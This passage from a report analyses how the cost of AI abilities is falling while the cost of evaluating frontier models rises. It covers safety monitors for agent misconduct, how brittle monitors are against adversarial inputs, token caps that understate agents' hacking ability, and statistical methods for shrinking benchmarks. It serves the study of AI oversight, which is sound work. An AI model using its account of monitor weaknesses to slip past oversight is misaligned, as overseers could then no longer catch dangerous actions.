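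The error can also run the other way, because token prices can rise while the cost of a given ability falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the total cost. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

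### Thirteenfold a year

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman with Luke Emberson, September 2026) is Epoch AI's fullest measurement of how the price of a given ability has changed. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on each over the past three years. On average, the price fell by 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original price remains after a year (0.53^4), a thirteenfold fall. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the results in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

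The main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. This is much steeper than the average fall of thirteenfold a year, which would come to less than 50-fold over the same period.

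The rate at which prices fall varies with the subject. Prices fell by 39 to 43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year) on game-based puzzles and by 50 to 52% a quarter (16- to 19-fold a year) on mathematics. The rate varies even more with how long ago a model first reached a given score. The price of a score falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model has just reached it for the first time, and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later.

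If the rate slows evenly between those two points, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering an ability, and that competition and better technology then quickly bring the price down. Technical reasons probably contribute too. Developers prioritize ability when they build the first model to reach a score, and once it exists they can distil it into a smaller, cheaper one.

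An operator budgeting for a monitor should therefore ask how long models have had the ability it needs. If a model from two years ago was already good enough, most of the saving has already happened, and the operator can expect the price to fall closer to fivefold a year than thirteenfold.

The long-run comparisons in the Epoch report rest on less data. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Epoch tracked AI costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier part of its curve, partly from outside research. Epoch's series for the price of computation ends in 2001. Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of computation. On a logarithmic scale, that means computation became about 1.5 times cheaper each year. If that pace has continued, cheaper chips explain only a small part of a thirteenfold fall in the price of AI.

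### Algorithms, chips and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to measure how much of the fall in price comes from better algorithms. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs by the lowest price on archived pages from Artificial Analysis. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME (an American mathematics competition for school students) and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs. The sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

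They fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × time + error

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. β2 is the change in log price per unit of time for models with the same score. If the logarithm is natural and time is measured in years, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β2) each year.

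The main result excludes every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a buyer would have no reason to choose it. Among the remaining models, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on the mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7-fold, but its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall. This uncertainty matters for agents because fixing bugs, which SWE-bench Verified tests, is the closest of the three tasks to agent work.

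Overall, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given ability fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch later estimated a 13-fold annual fall, a small difference compared with the uncertainty. Both groups found that prices fell fastest in mathematics.

Gundlach and colleagues first looked at open models alone to isolate the effect of algorithms. Anyone with suitable chips can download an open model and sell access to it, so competition should push its price down towards the cost of running it. A company that owns a closed model can charge more and cut its margin later. The researchers therefore attribute the faster fall in closed models' prices to competition. They then divided the open-model rate by the gain from cheaper chips, assuming that the hardware cost of a given performance falls by 30% a year. The table shows this calculation, but uses the rate for all models instead of a separate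 rate for closed models.

| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall, all models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Yearly fall, open models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Difference, attributed to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Remainder, attributed to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The factors multiply, so the total for GPQA Diamond is 1.2 × 1.4 × 3.2, which is 5.3 apart from rounding. The remainder is nearly the same on both benchmarks, at about threefold a year, but its 90% intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 and from 1.4 to 7.9.

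The estimate of competition's share in the price decline is less convincing. Each model has the same token price on both benchmarks, so a cut in profit margins should lower the cost of both about equally. The estimated reductions are instead 1.2-fold for one and 2.5-fold for the other. Closed models may have improved faster at mathematics for technical reasons, or the difference may be noise, since the intervals are wide.

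The chip adjustment may also be slightly too large. The title of the work that Gundlach and colleagues cite for it gives the improvement in performance per dollar as around 30% a year. Using that factor of 1.3 instead of 1.4 would raise the gain attributed to algorithms to about 3.5-fold.

The choice of sample matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the open models instead of only the best-value ones, the price fell only 1.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.7-fold on the mock AIME. After the chip adjustment, the GPQA figure is below 1, which means no algorithmic gain. They explain that developers build many models for speed or abilities that these tests don't cover. That is reasonable, and an operator who is free to choose will buy from the best-value group. But the threefold gain describes the best choice on the market each month, and an operator who stays with one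 family of models could easily see a smaller gain.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, used token prices from 2020 to 2026 and reached a different split. Chips contributed −0.9% of the cost reduction, and factors other than the measured inputs contributed 103.7%. Du attributes this unexplained part to better software and model design, but because the data are prices, it probably also includes shrinking profit margins. Margins do seem to have mattered, because Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when GPT-4o offered GPT-4's ability at a sixth of the price and the Chinese company DeepSeek started a price war. The data of Gundlach and colleagues begin in April 2024, so almost all of them come from a period of unusually fierce competition.

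Chips may have become more important since then. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that total capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computation had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computation could therefore serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. Anyone who adjusts for hardware progress by counting only arithmetic per dollar would attribute this gain to algorithms.

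### How much of the fall reaches an evaluator

Gundlach and colleagues count distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and better training data as algorithmic progress. Their threefold gain therefore includes both serving gains and substitution gains, and only the serving gains help an evaluator.

*How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, an earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, split the price of a model into the number of active parameters it needs for a given quality and the cost per parameter. Distillation and mixture-of-experts designs reduce the number of active parameters (substitution gains), while caching and speculative decoding reduce the cost per parameter (serving gains). The cost per parameter had fallen less for high-quality models, which most need testing for dangerous abilities, than for other models.

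The thirteenfold fall is therefore a poor guide to evaluation budgets. It applies to the judge but not to the target model. (New target models also tend to cost more to run than the ones before them.)

### Why other estimates are much higher

In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. People still quote the upper figure, but it is based on only four models. It matches the line that Epoch fitted to the price of reaching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024. Two other models then reached the score at lower prices, and in December Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, reached it for $0.12. That is a 62-fold fall in seven months, and extending the fitted line to a full year gives a fall of roughly 900-fold.

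Longer data series showed slower price declines. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on the same exam fell 40-fold a year between March 2023 and December 2024, according to Epoch's fitted line. The actual prices at the start and end of that period, $37.50 and $0.12, imply a decline of about 27-fold a year. Epoch said at the time that the fastest declines had all occurred in the most recent year and might not last.

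Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch's. They counted the tokens each model used, while Epoch compared prices per token. Their data start in April 2024 and leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark.

How much the token count explains is uncertain. Evaluation costs had fallen about as fast as token prices, according to a passage reproduced on the blog Simian Words, apparently from Epoch's own notes. However, the models that set the record lows in Epoch's data, such as Phi 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not write long reasoning. In February 2026 Epoch AI described the old estimate as weak evidence, because it left out reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to distortion by models tuned to the tests or trained on their questions.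 Epoch put the trend very roughly at a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

Very high estimates have continued to appear. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) built on an earlier calculation that the price per token was falling about 82-fold a year. He measured the cost of running the full Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of several benchmarks, and fitted a trend line for each of several scores. The median fall was 73-fold a year. Weighting each line by how precisely it fitted gave an average of about 32,000-fold, but leaving out a single score reduced that to 27-fold. The first model to reach that score in his data was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had a high price per token and used many tokens.

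Price drops measured over short intervals can easily produce enormous yearly rates. Suppose the first model to reach some score costs $100 to test, and a month later another company releases one that reaches the same score for $20. The price has fallen fivefold in a month, which is equivalent to a yearly factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The rate is that high because the first model was expensive for its score and a cheaper one happened to follow soon, not because the technology improved that fast.

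Estimates of efficiency gains in training also disagree. The usual estimate is that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of given ability by about threefold a year, but comparisons of released models with equal test scores give rates several times higher. The usual estimate is probably too low for a developer who is catching up with others, because it covers only the first and largest stage of training and misses gains from later stages and from distillation. The rates from released models are probably too high, because newer models may be better tuned to the tests and because an inefficiently trained first model makes every later one look efficient. Savings in training reduce the cost of oversight only when they lead to a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

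The better data fit a 5- to 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given ability for a buyer who switches models freely. Prices fall 50-fold or more a year only for abilities that have just appeared.

### From test scores to monitors

A cheaper model with the same ability can replace a monitor, so the price of a given ability matters more for monitoring than for evaluation. Even so, the price of reaching a benchmark score is a poor estimate of the price of a monitor, for several reasons.

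Developers tune models to well-known tests. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Epoch AI accepts that a model can improve on a particular test without improving as much on real tasks. Epoch AI also says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that part of the fast fall in prices may come from measuring with benchmarks, on which such models do unusually well. Brittleness matters more in a monitor than it does to an ordinary user, who may hardly notice it, because some people look for inputs on which the monitor fails. Its operator therefore can't assume that two models with the same benchmark score will catch the same attacks.

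Some of the savings come from shortening long outputs, which monitors don't write. In the FrontierMath comparison, the cost fell entirely because the newer model wrote fewer tokens, but a monitor that writes a 200-token verdict has few tokens to cut. Writing accounts for $800 of the chat monitor's $2,800 daily bill, so eliminating that cost would save only 29%.

In their earlier analysis, which used data up to mid-2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of input tokens at a given quality was falling almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens. They calculated a combined price using three input tokens for each output token, as Artificial Analysis does. The cost of running a monitor that reads ten tokens for each one it writes would have fallen faster than that combined price.

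Among the cheapest models, progress has brought better models more than lower prices. Du estimates that the token price of this class halves every 1.1 years. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens in February 2025, and GPT-6 Luna cost the same in September 2026. An operator who moved a monitor from the first to the second would have got a much more capable monitor at the same input price. The thirteenfold fall saves money only if the operator was paying for a more expensive model and can now switch to a cheap one.

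Prices also include profits and losses. Nils Lehr, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so falling prices partly reflect subsidies. A constant subsidy would lower the price without changing how fast it falls. The rate overstates the fall in costs only if margins shrank or subsidies grew during the period. Suppose sellers charged twice their costs in 2023 and half their costs in 2026. The change in margins would account for a fourfold fall in prices over three years, and the thirteenfold yearly fall in prices would correspond to about an eightfold yearly fall in costs. Even with subsidies that enormous, most of the trend would remain. Subsidies matter more for future budgets, because a company that stops selling at a loss has to raise its prices, and a monitoring budget based on the old prices would be too small.

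### What a price series for detection would need

These series cover exam questions, mathematics, games and programming. None of them tracks the price of a fixed detection rate, such as the cost of catching 90% of some set of dangerous actions.

A series for monitors could use the same method with a different test. Researchers would collect a fixed set of traces, some with planted misconduct and many without, and run each new model on them as a monitor. For each date, they would record:

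detection price = lowest (monitor cost + cost of reviewing its alerts) among monitors that catch at least 90% of the planted cases

The formula has to include the review cost because any monitor can reach 90% by flagging nearly everything. Suppose the chat monitor costs $2,800 a day to run and wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 million harmless exchanges, and each alert costs $1 to review. The 10,000 alerts bring the total to $12,800. If a new model catches just as much at a tenth of the running cost but wrongly flags 0.3%, the total rises to $30,280. A second commenter on the Epoch summary similarly expected the price of finished AI work in general, including retries, checks and a person's approval, to fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score.

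Measuring such low false-alarm rates takes many harmless traces. With 10,000 traces, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% would raise about 10 alerts, and chance alone could make it 4 or 16. With 100,000, it would raise about 100, give or take 20. Running the monitor on 100,000 exchanges of 2,000 tokens would cost $28 at the prices used for the chat monitor, or $2,400 at flagship prices. Long agent traces would cost many times more, but for chat the computation is affordable. Finding realistic misconduct and labeling it correctly would be harder than paying for the computation.

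The researchers would need a separate price for each kind of attack, because an average would misstate them all. Given how the very small monitors did in the tests by Pramod and colleagues, the price of catching harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts may already be close to the price of the cheapest model on the market, while the price of catching instructions hidden in a tool's output is still high.

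The test set would have to stay secret, or developers would soon train on it. It would also go out of date as attackers learned new methods and the monitored agents became more capable. People who compile consumer price indexes have a similar problem when products disappear from shops, and they solve it by pricing the old and new products in the same month. Researchers could likewise run several monitors on both the old and new traces, and use the results to link the two parts of the series.

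Linking would keep the difficulty constant, which would give operators only part of what they need to know. The price of catching the misconduct of 2026 may fall quickly, but an operator in 2028 will have to catch whatever the agents of 2028 do. It would help to publish a second series that uses traces from the newest agents each year. If misconduct becomes harder to spot as fast as monitors improve, the price in that series could stay flat while the price at constant difficulty falls thirteenfold a year.

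Companies that run monitors already have some of the data. OpenAI, for example, switched its Codex reviewer to GPT-5.6 Luna. If it published how often the old and new reviewers each caught dangerous actions from the same set, and how often each blocked harmless ones, those results would be the first two points in a series on detection.

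## Why evaluation bills rise while unit prices fall

The price of a given ability falls each year, but evaluators need to test the year's best models, and that has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified on the models that set records on each, and found that it rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. The range is rough because few models set records, so the sample has only seven prices for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks.

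Evaluation bills can rise while unit prices fall because higher scores can require much more inference. For example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much of it, a record score costs ten times as much as before. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per test, but the share was much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

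### What agent evaluations cost

Gundlach and colleagues left out most tests of agents, which usually cost more than exams. The fullest public accounts come from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), who tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, and the average run cost $1.84 and used about 115,000 tokens. They didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, because they expected that test alone to cost about $20,000.

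Their price list also shows that new flagship models don't reliably get cheaper. In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10. By November 2026, each company's flagship cost $8 for input and $40 for output. Anthropic's prices had almost halved, but OpenAI's had risen more than sixfold for input and fourfold for output.

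In *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and test results, compiles the cost of running one agent through a whole benchmark once.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software bugs | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610 |
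| GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

Much of the spread within a row comes from the choice of model, but the agent's set-up (the prompts, tools and control program around the model) also matters. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 comparison by the Exgentic project, in which the most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. Higher spending often didn't improve results. One agent cost $2,828 to run on GAIA and got 28.5% right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6%. But an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities can't just pick the cheapest set-up. Attackers will look for the one that works best, so the evaluator may have to pay to test several.

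In PaperBench, the judge can cost more than the agent it grades. Running the agent on OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. The judge then has to check 8,316 criteria across those papers, which costs $1,320 with the small model o3-mini. With o1 as judge, it would cost about $16,600, about twice as much as running the agent. Substitution gains, in this case from using a smaller model as judge, therefore reduce this part of the bill.

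Some evaluation costs don't depend on tokens. In MLE-Bench, the agent trains models of its own, and about half of the $5,500 cost pays for 1,800 hours of chip time. Cheaper language models wouldn't reduce that half.

All these figures are for a single pass, but an agent's results vary from run to run. Hugging Face reports that on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on one attempt to 25% if it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Detecting rare misbehaviour takes far more runs. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

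These costs are a burden mainly for outside testers, since they are small for a large developer. Even $320,000 is less than 1% of the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face assumes for training a leading model.

### How a token limit hides ability

Evaluators usually control the bill by capping the tokens an agent may use on each task. An agent that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it was close to solving it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured how much these caps understate agents' abilities.

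In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI unusually large compute allowances on five benchmarks. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right (for medical questions, how good it was), and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task under each condition, and the researchers counted its best answer. The next table gives the average gain over the usual cap, or over the highest published cap where caps varied.

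| Benchmark | Usual cap, tokens | Cap in the experiment | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

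The two large gains need some discounting. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model got feedback on whether its answer was right and 8.3 points without that feedback. Counting the best of many answers also overstates a model's usefulness to someone who can't tell which answer is correct. A hacker can tell because an attack either works or fails, but someone who asks for help with a dangerous experiment often can't.

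The small gains for software may understate how much extra compute improves performance. The TerminalBench comparison starts from the longest time limit in use, 3.3 hours, whereas the median task's limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower baseline and reports that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Even the flat result for HealthBench depends on the method. Longer runs didn't help, but splitting the same allowance among ten separate attempts raised the share of questions with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%.

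The effect was clearest on hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier AISI tests of ten models on 71 tasks in which an agent must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in tests on a similar set, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs as much as all the spending before it.

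An evaluation with a small token budget can therefore be falsely reassuring. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. If a developer required stronger safeguards for any model that solved more than 20%, the result at 2 million tokens would not trigger them. The error is always an underestimate, because a larger budget can reveal further successes but can't undo those already shown.

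Token caps also distort comparisons between models, because they cut off the longest tasks first and newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI estimates each model's time horizon for hacking, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, though the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. Among models from the past year, the trend in the horizon is about 60% steeper at the higher cap, so evaluators with small budgets would also underestimate how fast hacking ability is growing. Evaluators need longer tasks to measure newer models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI notes solved nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens.

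Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task grew roughly in line with the time a person needs, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. AISI had earlier found that time horizons, measured with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, doubled every 4.7 months, or grew almost sixfold a year. If an evaluator's hardest tasks lengthened at that rate, it would need about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens per task each year. The cost of serving each token would have to fall by the same factor to keep the bill level. Newer models offset some of this growth. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve.

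Other experiments disagree about how long extra tokens keep helping. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks and reports that every system kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though ever more slowly. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten leading models reached a plateau as a single run grew longer. AISI's agents used methods that compress the agent's history, which that experiment left out, and this may explain part of the difference. A higher reasoning setting also brought equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues.

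An evaluator can check whether a particular cap was high enough. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply the score is still rising at the end:

slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log10(2)

A score of 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million gives a slope of about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers treat a slope below 1 as a plateau. Checking for a plateau needs no extra runs, because each run's record includes when the agent solved the task.

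Generous token caps also cost less than they seem to, because many runs end early. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average, and each cost less than $60. If that average held for all 71 tasks, running each task five times would cost about $3,550 per model. The cost also depends heavily on prompt caching, which at the flagship prices of November 2026 cuts the price of 50 million input tokens from $400 to $20 if they all come from the cache.

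### Expensive to reveal, soon cheap to use

Evaluators need to test new abilities early, when testing is most expensive, as Cottier (2025) explains in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. A model may show a new ability only when someone spends heavily on running it, but soon afterwards many people can afford the same ability. Early testing gives society time to prepare. An evaluator who waited a year or two would pay much less to test the same ability, but users would already have it by then. Cottier put the cost of thorough and timely testing at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

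He relied on Epoch AI's old estimate of a 9- to 900-fold yearly fall in prices, but the argument also works with a slower fall. A simple formula shows how much an evaluator would have to spend:

test budget per task = what a user will pay per task × (yearly fall in price)^(years of warning)

Suppose an attacker will pay $10 per attempt and the evaluator wants two years' warning. If prices fall tenfold a year, the evaluator has to spend $1,000 per attempt. The figure is $250 if prices fall fivefold a year and $1,690 if they fall thirteenfold. By this measure, AISI's runs at $10 each give no warning, because almost any attacker could already pay for them. Two years' warning on the 71 hacking tasks, with five runs each at $1,000, would cost $355,000 per model.

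Spending more on testing today's model is an imperfect way to predict what next year's model will do. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks that older ones had not reliably solved even with the largest budgets. Results from a large budget therefore give a lower limit on what cheap models will be able to do later.

A developer can restrict who uses a hosted model, which may delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but only until an open model catches up. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimated lag of a few months to a year.

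### Do high running costs persist?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the best models will stay expensive to run because of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he says that this stage helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. In one of his examples, the reasoning was about 30 times longer than before. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

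Ord estimated the trade-off between inference and reinforcement learning from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. The score on the AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. The second slope is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

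Developers could at first afford tenfold increases in the computation used for reinforcement learning because it was a tiny part of training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as the earlier stage, another tenfold increase raises the total training bill from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. In November 2025, Ord concluded that most further gains from reinforcement learning would require longer and longer reasoning.

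Replying for Epoch AI in February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but argued that the burden is temporary. If a complex job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall brings the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. He also doubted the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, the charts have few points, and a better training algorithm can make the slope much steeper. In one experiment at a far smaller scale, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one.

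The later estimate of a thirteenfold yearly fall supports Denain on the price of a fixed ability. But the two men are largely describing different costs. A monitor's operator can wait for the cheaper models Denain describes, while an evaluator has to test each new flagship model when it appears.

A high cost per task may still be low compared with a person's wages. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a chart from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. It divides the cost of each task by the hours a person would need for it, then compares this hourly cost with a software engineer's wage of $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, o3 cost $40 an hour and Grok 4 cost 40 cents. Hourly costs rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on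 two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, half of which it failed.

These numbers are old and uncertain. The chart covers few models, and Ord suspects that METR's provisional prices made OpenAI's models look several times too expensive. Denain, crediting Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, agrees that the comparison with human cost matters even for the first, expensive version of an ability. For dangerous abilities, wages may be the wrong comparison, because a criminal who can't find an expert willing to help might pay more than the normal rate.

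### Who can still test, and what they publish

Money and access both limit outside testers. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. It says that budgets now constrain academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists before skills do.

Building the tests is also becoming more expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder hacking benchmark with serious, unpublished software flaws. Governments such as Russia's and North Korea's bid for the same flaws, and information about one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, a price that cheaper inference does not lower.

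Other testers told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often shared a single connection with other testing groups, and the developer limited how much they could send through it. At a limit of a million tokens a minute, 355 hacking runs averaging 20 million tokens each would take almost five days, even if nobody else used the connection. Even a tester with a generous grant would have to lower the token cap or drop some tasks, and could then miss abilities that appear only in long runs. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems arise because developers grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

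Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should examine a model before its training ends, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Testing this early would multiply the evaluation bill by the number of intermediate versions tested.

Readers of published results often can't tell how thorough a test was. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, developers' reports and leaderboards with scores on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 57 reported no cost limit, 42 reported no token limit and 34 didn't say how many times the agent attempted each task. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that also found costs and details of the agent's set-up missing from many evaluations. Without those details, a low score could be due to either a weak model or a small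 budget.

Publishing full evaluation records would save money. According to Hugging Face, developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same models on the same benchmarks. It recommends a shared format for results, so that the next group can spend its budget on new tests. Publishing full records is better suited to ordinary benchmarks than to tests of dangerous capabilities, because attackers can learn how to carry out an attack from the record of a successful one.

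## Getting the same answer from fewer test runs

An evaluator who can't switch to a cheaper target model can still run the target fewer times. Statistical methods help the evaluator choose test questions well and draw more information from each answer. These savings multiply with those from more efficient serving. If better software makes each run 20% cheaper and a better test design needs a tenth of the runs, the total cost falls by 92%.

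*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin et al., 2026) reviews 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks. Benchmarks can be shrunk because many of their questions overlap. If almost every model that solves one question also solves another, running both adds little information. On several widely used benchmarks, running fewer than 20% of the questions gave results close to those of the full set.

### How informative a question is

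Item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams for people, gives every test taker an ability θ. Every question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the two-parameter version:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 2, a model one unit more able has an 88% chance, and a model one unit less able has a 12% chance. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is only weak evidence of ability.

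An answer is also weak evidence when the question is far too easy or far too hard for the model. Statisticians measure this with the Fisher information, which for the formula above is:

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance of a right answer. With a discrimination of 2, the information is 1 when difficulty matches ability and 0.07 when the model's ability is two units above the difficulty. One well-matched question gives about as much information as 14 easy ones. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 ÷ √(total information). Reducing the standard error to 0.2 takes 25 well-matched questions or about 350 easy ones.

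### Choosing the questions

One approach is to test models on a small, fixed subset of the questions. Researchers collect the answers of many earlier models and group the questions that the same models tend to get right. They then give the new model one question from each group and weight the result by the group's size. If a group contains 300 of 1,000 questions, the one chosen from it counts for 30% of the score. Hugging Face reports that tinyBenchmarks, a method of this kind, cut the general-knowledge exam MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

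An adaptive test chooses each question in light of the answers so far. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, present a method called ATLAS. They used public results from more than 3,000 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question in five benchmarks, along with a third number for the chance of a lucky guess. ATLAS then tests a new model in these steps:

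1. Assume an ability of 0, the middle of the scale, and ask the question whose difficulty is closest to it.
2. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far and calculate the standard error.
3. Stop if the model has answered at least 30 questions and the standard error is below a chosen limit, or if the model has answered 500 questions.
4. Otherwise, calculate how informative each unused question would be at the current ability estimate. Pick one at random from the top five, ask it and return to step 2.

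The random choice keeps the test from relying too heavily on one type of question.

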